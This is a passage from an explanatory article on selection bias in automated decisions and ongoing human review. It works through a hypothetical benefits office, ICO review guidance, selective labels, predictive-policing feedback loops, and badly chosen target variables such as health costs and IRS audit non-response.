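# Selection bias in automated decisions and ongoing human review of a system's outputs

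## What selection bias and ongoing human review are

Selection bias is error that arises because the cases someone can see differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. A doctor who knows a disease only from the patients who reach hospital will think it deadlier than it is, because people with mild cases stay at home. Public bodies and companies have the same problem when they use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a visit from an investigator. They usually learn the truth about the people the software selected and very little about everyone else, and then they train and evaluate the software on what they learned.

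Ongoing human review is one way to deal with selection bias. People repeatedly examine a system's individual outputs and overall results, and they have the power to change both. How much they can learn depends heavily on which cases they look at, so a review can suffer from selection bias as easily as the software can.

### Scores, flags and outcomes

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe automated decision systems as tools that use statistical patterns in historical data to make predictions about individuals that inform decisions about them. American judges use such tools to help decide whom to release before trial. Hospitals use them to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and schools use them to identify pupils who may drop out. A tool can be as simple as a regression on a few numbers.

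A typical system uses an institution's data about a person to calculate a score, which is meant to be higher when some event is more likely. The institution sets a threshold, and the system flags cases that score above it for refusal, investigation or closer checking. With a lower threshold, the system flags more of the cases the institution is looking for, but also more people who have done nothing wrong.

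The score is a prediction, which Liu and colleagues want to distinguish from the decision (what the institution does) and the outcome (what turns out to be true of the case). A prediction may not change decisions. In one large pilot, for example, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested an employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines "decision" broadly. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a page of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the country's main data protection law, describes a decision as a conclusion that follows some analysis and may influence what an organisation does or engage a person's rights. An automatic finding about whether someone qualifies for a benefit, and for how much, counts as a decision,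 but a payment system's rejection of a type of card its owner ruled out in advance does not, because a person made that choice. Under this definition, a system contributes to a decision whether it lets a claim through or stops it.

A wrong flag is a flagged case that proper examination shows should not have been flagged, and a missed case is an unflagged one that should have been. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. In that evaluation, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. The evaluators could count the missed patients because sepsis leaves traces in a patient's records whether or not the model raises an alert, but a wrongly paid benefit claim may leave no trace.

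### A benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 100,000 applications, 80,000 from people in group A and 20,000 from people in group B. The groups might be age bands or nationalities. In each group, 2% of the applications are wrongful, meaning the applicant has no right to the money. That makes 1,600 wrongful applications in group A and 400 in group B, but the office does not know these figures.

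The office's system scores every application and flags 3,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Officials examine all 5,000 flagged files before the office pays anything on them, and the example assumes for simplicity that they always reach the right answer. They confirm 600 wrongful claims in group A and 200 in group B. The office pays the other 95,000 applications without looking at them.

| | Group A | Group B | Total | Can the office see it? |
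|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Flagged files | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Confirmed wrongful | 600 | 200 | 800 | Yes |
| Wrong flags | 2,400 | 1,800 | 4,200 | Yes |
| Unflagged files | 77,000 | 18,000 | 95,000 | Only how many there are |
| Missed cases | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | No |
| All wrongful claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 | No |

The office can calculate its hit rate, the share of flagged cases that examination confirms (800 out of 5,000, or 16%). It cannot calculate the share of all wrongful claims it catches (800 out of 2,000, or 40%), because the 2,000 includes missed cases, which it cannot see.

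An analyst who knows that the 16% doesn't apply to all applicants could still misread the results by dividing each group's confirmed wrongful claims by its applications. This gives 0.75% for group A and 1% for group B, so group B seems to claim wrongfully a third more often. The true rates are equal. The gap appears because officials examined one in ten of group B's files but only about one in 27 of group A's, so they found a larger share of group B's wrongful claims. The hit rates are 20% for group A and 10% for group B, which could persuade another analyst that group B is more honest. Both analysts have done their sums correctly, but they would need to know what is in the 95,000 unopened files to compare the true rates.

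Examining more flagged files doesn't help. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves this for a related problem, in which an organisation has to find the best of several options using automatic scores that may be biased, and can send some cases to human auditors. If the scores determine which cases the auditors see, a simple estimate that ignores this selection can settle on a wrong value even as the number of audits grows without limit. Similarly, if officials in the benefits office examined only flagged files for a decade, they would know the 16% very precisely but learn nothing about the 1,200 missed cases. To learn about those, they would need a random control sample that includes unflagged cases, and they would have to examine it as carefully as the flagged files.

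### Three jobs that go by the name of human review

The phrase "human review" covers reviews that happen at different times and give reviewers different powers, and an organisation that has one kind can easily believe it has the others.

One job of a human reviewer is to decide each case before the decision takes effect, as an official does when examining a flagged file before payment. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call such a person a gate, since the process can produce no decision without them. They call a person who can stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself a switch. Someone who must approve a computer's action before it happens is a gate, while someone who has a limited time to veto it is a switch. The two roles may feel much alike to the person at the screen, but if that person is away, the computer waits for approval in the first case and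 goes ahead in the second.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a person must review every decision about an individual and be able to change the result before the organisation applies it. The ICO points out that ad hoc spot checks fall short because they leave some decisions unchecked. In the benefits office, a person reviews the 5,000 flagged files before any result is applied, but no one reviews the other 95,000.

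An official can also re-examine a sample of finished decisions, including both paid and refused claims, to check whether each was right. Baum and Laux class this kind of periodic review as delayed correction because it can lead someone to adjust the system's settings or retrain it, which changes later decisions but not the one under review. The office can reopen an old file and pay a claimant it wrongly turned away, but that takes a fresh decision about that person, and money that arrives months late does not undo the harm of unpaid rent.

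The remaining job is to review results in aggregate, without opening individual files. Managers or analysts look at counts of flags, confirmations and overrides (human decisions that depart from the system's output) by group and by month. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight when it leads people to recalibrate, redesign or retrain a system, or to change the staffing and procedures around it. Systemic oversight uses data gathered over days or weeks. One of their examples is checking fairness between groups, which individual decisions do not reveal. An official who clears one wrongly flagged applicant from group B has no reason to suspect a wider problem. A manager who sees that nine in ten flags are wrong for group B, against eight in ten for group A, can ask about the difference.

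Writers often describe these differences as positions around a loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux think the spatial picture obscures more than it clarifies, and they have a point. "On the loop" could describe someone ready to stop the system or someone who reads last week's logs, and only the first can prevent a wrong decision about a current applicant.

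Ongoing human review here means re-examining finished decisions and reviewing aggregate results, repeatedly, for as long as the system runs. A chart of monthly hit rates made only from flagged files reflects how those files were selected, however often it is updated, and only re-examined unflagged files can supply the missing figures. The re-examined files must also be counted, or they remain individual cases. Ongoing review differs from a one-off fairness test, which compares a system's results across groups on one dataset at one time, because it is repeated and includes the power to act. Gaube and colleagues include intervention in their definition of human oversight and measure its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely or less severe. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and that overseers can miss errors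 or introduce their own.

Complaints are a poor substitute for ongoing review because they are also a selected set of cases. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets out a right to "human intervention", under which someone can ask a person to reconsider a significant decision that a system made alone. The ICO advises organisations to analyse the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. Complaints may well be where a fault first shows, but they would miss many errors. Someone who receives money they aren't entitled to is unlikely to contest the payment, so few of the 1,200 missed cases would appear among the complaints. Wrongly refused people who lack the time or confidence to object would also be largely absent.

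### The regulator's toolkit

The ICO has explicitly linked selection bias to human review. Its *New data protection audit framework launched to help organisations improve compliance* (2024) presents nine toolkits that organisations can use to check their own practice, including one on artificial intelligence. According to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers.

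The ICO's *Human review*, a page in the AI toolkit, calls for meaningful human checks, where appropriate, to limit the "eroding of privacy through selection bias" and to counter attempts to get round privacy controls. The wording reflects a data protection regulator's concerns, and a person whose benefit stops because of a skewed model may not think of the harm as a loss of privacy. The page does not define selection bias, but it gives two reasons why reviews fail. One is automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the other is that people cannot interpret some systems' outputs.

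The ICO expects a written test plan that gives the testing criteria, the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the tolerance, which is how far results may fall short of the target before the organisation treats it as a problem. Fixing the tolerance in writing makes it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards. The organisation should also log every time a reviewer overrides the system, with the reasons. In the benefits office, written reasons for clearing 4,200 flags might show that the same harmless fact, such as a recent change of address, keeps pushing scores over the threshold.

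Reviewers need suitable qualifications, training, and a caseload small enough that they can give each file proper time. They should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and the ICO wants their reporting lines written into job descriptions. The results of their reviews go to senior management. An organisation that hires an outside firm to do the reviews still has to check that they happen when and as it directed.

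The ICO lists a fallback only among the options to consider. It suggests having an alternative ready in case reviewers find something that casts doubt on the system's competence, and agreeing how long to use it while developers make repairs. The alternative might be fully manual work or automated processing with a manual check. It is a little surprising that this is only an option, because an office without a fallback may find that its system is faulty and have no other way to pay people the next day.

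The ICO also asks for controls on the reviewers, because their mistakes can spread. If developers retrain a system on reviewers' decisions, one official who refuses applications too readily can make the system stricter towards applicants whom that official never met. The ICO asks for a record of what reviewers considered, a trial of the process on a sample of decisions, and a way to re-review or overturn decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". It also asks for separate review processes at the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it. An optional measure is to run "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

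The framework is for self-assessment, so it does not show how many organisations do any of this. In a draft impact assessment for its new guidance, ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The ICO's toolkit also asks organisations to document a sampling method and a sample size, but the page does not specify which files the sample should come from, so a documented sample can still be subject to selection bias. The benefits office could draw 500 files at random from the 5,000 flagged ones, have independent and well-trained reviewers re-examine them, find the error rate within tolerance and report the result to its directors. It would have documented its sampling method and sample size, but its reviewers would have opened none of the 95,000 unflagged files, which contain the missed cases.

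## Where selection enters a decision system

Selection can distort an institution's knowledge at several points in a case. Some people never apply. When someone does, an official or a system decides whether anyone opens the file, and the official may act on an impression that isn't recorded in the database. Developers then train the next version of the system on the results. The decision can also change what the person does afterwards, which changes the outcome the system is meant to predict.

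### People who never reach the records

Some people decide not to apply because of how an institution selects, so its procedure shapes the pool of applicants before it has judged anybody. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (2025) presents a mathematical model of colleges and employers in which applying is costly, so candidates study each organisation's selection procedure and then apply to only one.

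Selection bias can build up over time. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe how a group with low admission rates one year may apply less the next, until it disappears from the applicant pool. In their speech recognition example, non-native speakers stop using a product that works badly for them, so the company collects new recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. In one of their simulations, an online platform starts with about 500 users from each of two groups, one of which is less interested in the item the platform promotes. Users leave if they get no recommendation, and newcomers tend to resemble the users who stayed. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group has shrunk from 504 users to 89.

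When the people a system serves worst drop out, the visible sign is a fall in their group's share of applications or users. Accuracy figures may not reveal the problem, because they no longer include those people.

Other people are missing because nobody had a reason to record anything about them. Liu and colleagues point out that institutions mostly collect data for their own administration. Hospitals, for instance, record costs because they bill insurers, so developers looking for a measure of illness find costs.

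Police records have a similar gap. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use built from a national health survey and a simulated population matching the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. The estimates place drug use where users live, and critics objected that people also use drugs elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replies in *HRDAG's FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. The estimates are rough, but that objection seems unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference.

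Records of crimes that residents report are also selective. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who used surveys of how often victims in each district go to the police. The models in that simulation predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom report crimes, regardless of the actual crime rate. A police force could notice the problem only by comparing its records with a source it does not produce, such as a victim survey.

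### Cases whose outcome nobody learns

Once a case is in the system, the decision often determines whether anyone learns the truth about it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. The outcomes on file are therefore a consequence of earlier judges' choices, and the released defendants are not a random sample. (The paper also proposes a way to compare models with judges, called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release more people than others.)

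*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes an outcome that exists but stays hidden from one that never happens. A wrongful claim in an unopened file is still wrongful, so a later check can find it. But if a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment or default to find. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients with neurological injuries. Treatment decisions determine whose recovery anyone can observe, and the researchers have to rely on experts' guesses for the rest.

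Write Y = 1 for a wrongful claim and S = 1 for a file that officials examined. The rate among examined files, P(Y=1 | S=1), need not equal the rate among all files, P(Y=1). Bayes' rule gives the relation:

P(Y=1 | S=1) = P(Y=1) × P(S=1 | Y=1) / P(S=1)

The hit rate (the share of examined claims that are wrongful) equals the rate of wrongful claims overall only if officials examine the same share of wrongful claims as of all claims. An office looking for wrongful claims tries hard to examine a larger share of them. In the benefits office, 2% of claims are wrongful, and officials examine 40% of the wrongful claims but only 5% of all claims, so the hit rate is 2% × 40/5 = 16%.

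Medical data show the same effect on a smaller scale. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers took the rate among all the women to be 2%, based on national statistics. That implies a rate of about 1% among the women who had no mammogram, so applying the 3% to them would overstate their risk roughly threefold.

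Developers who train a model on such data must decide how to handle the missing outcomes. Suppose the benefits office wants a new model that, for simplicity, uses only the applicant's group. The developers could train it on only the 5,000 examined files. Or they could use all 100,000 files and count the unexamined ones as clean, since nobody found anything wrong with them.

| Estimated rate of wrongful claims | Group A | Group B |
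|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2% | 2% |
| Model trained on examined files only | 20% | 10% |
| Model trained with unexamined files counted as clean | 0.75% | 1% |

The two analysts who compared the groups earlier drew the wrong conclusions from these same figures, and each model would reproduce one of their mistakes. Both models use the same 800 confirmed claims, so whether group A or group B looks riskier depends only on how the missing outcomes are coded.

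Counting unexamined files as clean gives a measured rate equal to the true rate multiplied by the share of wrongful claims that officials examine, which is 37.5% in group A and 50% in group B. This makes group B, the more closely watched group, look worse. Training on examined files divides that measured rate by the share of all files examined, which is 3.75% in group A and 10% in group B. Group B then looks better, because officials examine so many of its files that wrongful claims make up a smaller share of those examined.

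A hit rate far from any plausible rate for the whole population is one symptom of selective labels. Another is a change in measured performance when the model hasn't changed. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated what happens when hospitals use models to identify laboratory tests that are unlikely to tell doctors anything new. If doctors follow the advice, they skip those tests, and the hospital gets no results to check the advice against. The simulation measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. When calculated only from the tests that doctors still ordered, AUROC fell short of the true figure by up to 20%, which could lead a hospital to drop a model that works.

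### What officials knew but did not write down

An analyst might hope to solve the problem by comparing like with like. If examined and unexamined files have the same recorded features X, perhaps the examined ones can stand in for the others. This works only if nothing else that bears on the outcome influenced the choice of files. A doctor who decides whether to order a test can see how much pain the patient is in, to use Balachandar and colleagues' example, but the database may have no field for it. Tested and untested patients with identical records then have different risks:

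P(Y=1 | X=x, S=1) ≠ P(Y=1 | X=x)

Suppose that before the benefits office had a system, its officials chose files by hand. Of 1,000 applicants with identical records, 20 claimed wrongfully. At the counter, 100 of the 1,000 gave contradictory answers, including 11 of the 20 wrongful claimants. The officials opened only those 100 files and did not record why. A model trained on the opened files would estimate an 11% risk for anyone with this record, when the true figure is 2%. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm would help, because the contradictory answers are not in the data.

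The problem shows up when the model starts choosing the files. It can't identify which applicants gave contradictory answers, so it selects from all 1,000 alike. Officials expected to confirm 11% of its flags but confirm about 2%, and they could easily mistake the lower rate for a sign that applicants had become more honest.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what an analyst can learn when a decider, such as a judge, had information that is missing from the records. For some measures of error, it derives a range of possible values. To get a single value, it has to assume that selection was as good as random among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

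Selecting files by score alone removes the influence of officials' impressions, but it violates the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of selection. Officials examine every file above the threshold and none below it, so no examined file resembles the ones they leave closed.

### How selection can reverse a past bias

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves that selection can lead an automated system to reverse the prejudices of the people whose decisions produced its data. Critics of automated decisions often expect the system to copy those prejudices.

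Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants like those in the counter example, with 20 wrongful claims in each group. The officials distrust group B and open all 1,000 of its files, but in group A they open only the 100 from people who gave contradictory answers. They confirm wrongful claims in 2% of the files they open in group B and 11% in group A. A model trained on the opened files would treat group A as more than five times as risky. By opening files from people in group B who gave no cause for suspicion, the officials make that group's data more representative and lower its hit rate.

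Rambachan and Roth model selection bias in police searches. An officer uses recorded and unrecorded information to estimate the chance that a pedestrian is carrying contraband, and searches the pedestrian if that estimate reaches a threshold c. For African Americans, a biased officer uses a lower threshold, c − τ, where τ measures the bias. As τ grows, the officer searches more African Americans who look less suspicious, so a smaller share of searches of African Americans finds contraband. As officers' bias increases, a model trained on their search results therefore predicts the same or a lower risk for African Americans. Its predictions for white pedestrians don't change.

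Selection bias also arises when prejudice reduces the number of recorded outcomes instead of increasing it. If a prejudiced manager hires only exceptional black applicants, those employees will tend to perform well, and a model trained on employees' performance will overrate black applicants in general.

The reversal disappears if developers count unsearched pedestrians as carrying nothing, or if they train the model to predict whether an officer would search. More biased officers then produce a model that is harsher on African Americans, as people usually expect. Similarly, in the benefits office, the closely watched group B looks better in a model trained only on examined files and worse in one that counts unexamined files as clean.

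Rambachan and Roth tested the argument on data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013, which included over 350,000 searches. They withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model to simulate unrecorded information. To simulate different degrees of officer bias, they discarded the results of half the searches, as if officers had never made them, and varied African Americans' share of the remaining half from 80% to 95%. As the simulated bias increased, fewer African Americans fell in the top half of predicted risk when the model learned from search results, and more did under either of the other methods.

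The proof relies on conditions that may fail in practice. The officers must record search results honestly, without planting or ignoring evidence. They may make random errors in judging risk, but their bias must be a different threshold for searching, not, for example, a stereotype that distorts their risk estimates for one group. The model must also use race or be able to infer it from other features, since otherwise the effect can go either way. The theorem describes what happens as bias increases, so it can't show that any particular model is fair. It does show that we can't infer the direction of a model's bias from the direction of its makers' or officials' bias alone.

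### Retraining on the system's own decisions

In the cases so far, human choices or an earlier system produced the training data. A feedback loop begins when a system's own decisions determine which data its developers later use to train or evaluate it. There is no such loop if new outcomes enter the data regardless of what the system decided.

Predictive policing is the best-studied example. Software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol those places, and the crimes they find go into the data for the next forecast. Lum and Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, to Oakland's drug records. It would have exposed black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. They then simulated a year in which officers recorded 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The predicted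 crime rates for those places rose further and further above those for other places. A widening gap like this is a sign of selection bias, especially if an independent measure of crime stays flat.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B.

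1. Each day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The model assumes that the officer's patrols are the only source of records, that the officer finds crime at its true rate, that patrols don't change the amount of crime, and that a record is only a count. The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

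If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, patrols should be split equally between them, but nothing in the process moves them toward an equal split. The long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution that depends only on the balls present at the start. With one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the share will probably end up near 60%, even if red balls outnumber black ones only because police used to patrol A more.

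If the rates differ, the urn overshoots. Let A's crime rate be 10% and B's 11%, so that B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. When the urn holds n_A red and n_B black balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

11 n_B / (10 n_A + 11 n_B)

With equal numbers of balls, this gives the correct 52.4%. But once 52.4% of the balls are black, the chance that the next new ball is black rises to 54.8%, because the officer now visits B more often and finds slightly more there on each visit. The formula counts B's higher crime rate again at every step. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%.

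This drift can be very slow. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with equal numbers of red and black balls becomes 60% black only after the number of red balls has grown about 58-fold. A police force's initial records could therefore matter more than the difference in crime for decades. A system that discards old records drifts faster because new ones then make up more of the urn.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police no matter where the officer is. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in area A and 20% in area B, and the system gives equal weight to reported crimes and crimes the officer discovers. A should get 33.3% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it 26.8%. With rates of 10% and 11%, A gets 46.4% instead of 47.6%, which is too small a gap to call a runaway loop.

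The researchers also ran the urn model with Oakland's records and estimated drug use, pairing the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. The one with more incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them when the model used only discovered crimes.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding some of the crimes that police discover. If police go to neighborhood A on 90% of days and neighborhood B on the other 10%, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. This cancels the effect of the extra visits to A, and in the paper's simulations the model then settled near each neighborhood's correct share of crime. The method works only if officers find crime at its true rate.

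### Objections to the policing model

Ensign and colleagues think patrols should ideally be proportional to crime, but a police chief might prefer to concentrate them in the area with the most crime. When crime rates differ, the officer in their urn model eventually goes to the neighbourhood with more crime, as such a chief would want. The result is harder to defend when the rates are equal, because the division of patrols then depends on old records and luck.

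The assumption that patrols don't affect crime is also doubtful. If patrols deter offenders, officers will find less crime in the places they visit most, which should slow the loop.

The best-supported objection is that commercial systems mostly use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop PredPol's method. Each day, officers were randomly given a map of 20 target areas drawn up by either the algorithm or a human analyst, without being told which. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as high with the algorithm's maps, but so was crime, and arrests per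 crime were similar or lower.

This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. It is weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because the two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions and a slow drift in the records would probably have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues add that they could not tell whether arrests were already biased, and that systems trained on arrests, or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue, might do worse.

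Lum and Isaac's study has a different weakness. As The Markup (2021) noted, it applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes rather than using the company's actual predictions. PredPol does not forecast drug crime. HRDAG answers on its page that the researchers chose drug crime because health surveys offer a comparison, and that reports from the public are also uneven. This seems a fair defence of the mechanism, but it does not show how large the effect is in any real city.

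Other simulations suggest that the feedback loop also arises in models more complex than an urn. Semsar and colleagues describe one in which Chapman and colleagues placed invented crimes at random and sent police to the ten areas PredPol's method ranked highest. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues also simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that the older practice of patrolling known hot spots produced similar loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot patrols on average over the whole period, but its bias grew faster, and in some versions it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias depends on the city's records, so a police force can't assume that Oakland's result applies to its own city.

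### Decisions that change the outcome

A decision can also alter the person or the outcome itself. Pagan and colleagues call all such effects "feedback loops" and sort those described in 24 papers into five types. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reprints the classification.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | A group with low admission rates stops applying |
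| Individual | The person | Recommended articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The data about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score |
| Model | The data for training | A lender learns only about the loans it granted |
| Outcome | The event the system predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

Several selection effects can operate at once in the same bank. They are not always harmful. In one simulation, a platform initially underestimated one group's interests, and the group's clicks on its recommendations gradually corrected the error.

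In the outcome loop, the lender charges more because the model predicts default, the extra cost causes the borrower to default, and the model looks accurate. One sign of this would be clearly different default rates among borrowers with almost identical scores just above and just below the cut-off for a higher interest rate. Interventions can also make a good prediction look wrong. Liu and colleagues cite the idea of "zombie predictions", in which a model trained before a reform keeps overestimating risk. For example, if a court starts offering services that reduce rearrests before trial, the old data describe defendants who never had that help.

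Researchers call predictions that change the behaviour they predict *performative*. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining can still settle on a stable model, one that best fits the population as it behaves under that model. Their main condition is, roughly, that people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Formally, it is εβ/γ < 1, where ε measures the strength of that reaction, β how sensitive the training is to changes in the data, and γ how sharply the training penalty curves around its minimum.

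That proof assumes that the developers see everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the guarantee fails when they see outcomes only for people the model accepted. In the paper's counterexample, every applicant would repay a loan. One recorded feature, x, is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum, and accepts anyone for whom θ times x is at least zero. With everyone's outcomes, the best θ is 0, and the lender accepts all applicants. But starting from any θ above 0, the lender accepts only people with x = +1 and sees all of them repay. Retraining then pushes θ to its maximum, the value farthest from the best one, and the lender keeps refusing the 90% who would have repaid.

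The model in this example is artificially crude because it cannot represent a case where everyone repays. But nobody in the example changes their behaviour, so selective labels can cause this failure without any performative effect.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender whose decisions affect applicants' later credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Retraining on accepted applicants alone left the model further from the stable one than their method did. Reusing data from earlier rounds worked almost no better, presumably because earlier versions of the model had refused similar people. Their method is designed for the worst plausible repayment rates among refused applicants, based on accepted applicants who resemble them. To determine which rates are plausible, the lender must know how much the chance of repayment differs between slightly different applicants.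 Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that the lender can't learn this from accepted applicants alone, and in one experiment they estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random.

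## Stating the purpose so that outputs can be checked against it

A lender that accepted applicants at random, or a benefits office that opened every file, would still have to decide what counts as an error. In the benefits office, "wrongful" has so far meant that the applicant has no right to the money. But the office's database might record something else, such as whether officials cancelled the claim, and developers can train a system only on what the database records. If reviewers check the system against the same database, they will miss any error that the system and the database share, no matter how they choose files.

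Before anyone sees the results, the institution should write down a standard from outside the system for reviewers to check its outputs against. Checking whether a flagged file really scored above the threshold will nearly always confirm that it did, so reviewers should instead check whether the claimant was entitled to the money, which may show that the flag was wrong.

### Purpose, target variable, score and decision rule

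A system's purpose is what it should achieve for the institution and the people it decides about. For the benefits office, that means paying people what they are entitled to, on time, and refusing everyone else. The target variable is the recorded quantity that developers build the system to predict, such as "claim cancelled after examination". The score is the system's prediction of that quantity for one case, and the decision rule, such as the office's threshold for flagging, turns the score into an action.

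A system can predict its target variable well and still fail its purpose. Suppose officials write to all 5,000 flagged claimants and cancel the claim of anyone who doesn't reply within two weeks. They cancel the 800 wrongful claims, but also 700 claims from entitled people who were ill, had moved house or didn't understand the letter. The database now shows 1,500 cancellations, a hit rate of 30% instead of 16%. A new model trained on those cancellations would partly predict who fails to answer letters, and it would look more successful as it got better at predicting that.

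The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), runs a similar risk. It conducts about 70% of its audits by post and generally disallows the item in question if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that one IRS division plans its audits from past results, so it may be selecting the kinds of return whose filers tend not to respond, instead of the kinds with confirmed errors. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers are more likely than others not to respond. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, warns that the IRS may be missing chances to identify the riskiest returns unless it reviews its automated selection with additional performance measures.

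### Health-care costs in place of health needs

The best-known study of a badly chosen target variable is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It draws on patient data from 2013 to 2015 to examine a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its target variable was how much each patient's care would cost.

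The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check against its own target would have shown little wrong. But a count of illnesses showed that, at the score for automatic referral, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and white patients with equal scores, the Black share of automatically referred patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

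The researchers then worked with the developer on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. A count of chronic conditions is only a stand-in for need, since it ignores how severe each condition is and whether extra care would help, but it is closer to the programme's purpose than the cost of care is.

### Overclaimed credits in place of unpaid tax

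The health-care developers used cost as a convenient measure of something harder to record. In American tax audits, the choice of target was also a matter of policy. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses data from about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. It also uses nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014, which show what the IRS would find in returns it doesn't normally audit.

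The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Their method combines the three using Bayes' rule and assumes they are unrelated among people of the same race. That assumption is probably false, but other ways of estimating race gave similar results.

They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. Let b be the probability that a taxpayer is Black, and let a be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it did not. The first estimate counts each taxpayer partly in both groups:

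Gap = Σ(b × a) / Σb − Σ((1 − b) × a) / Σ(1 − b)

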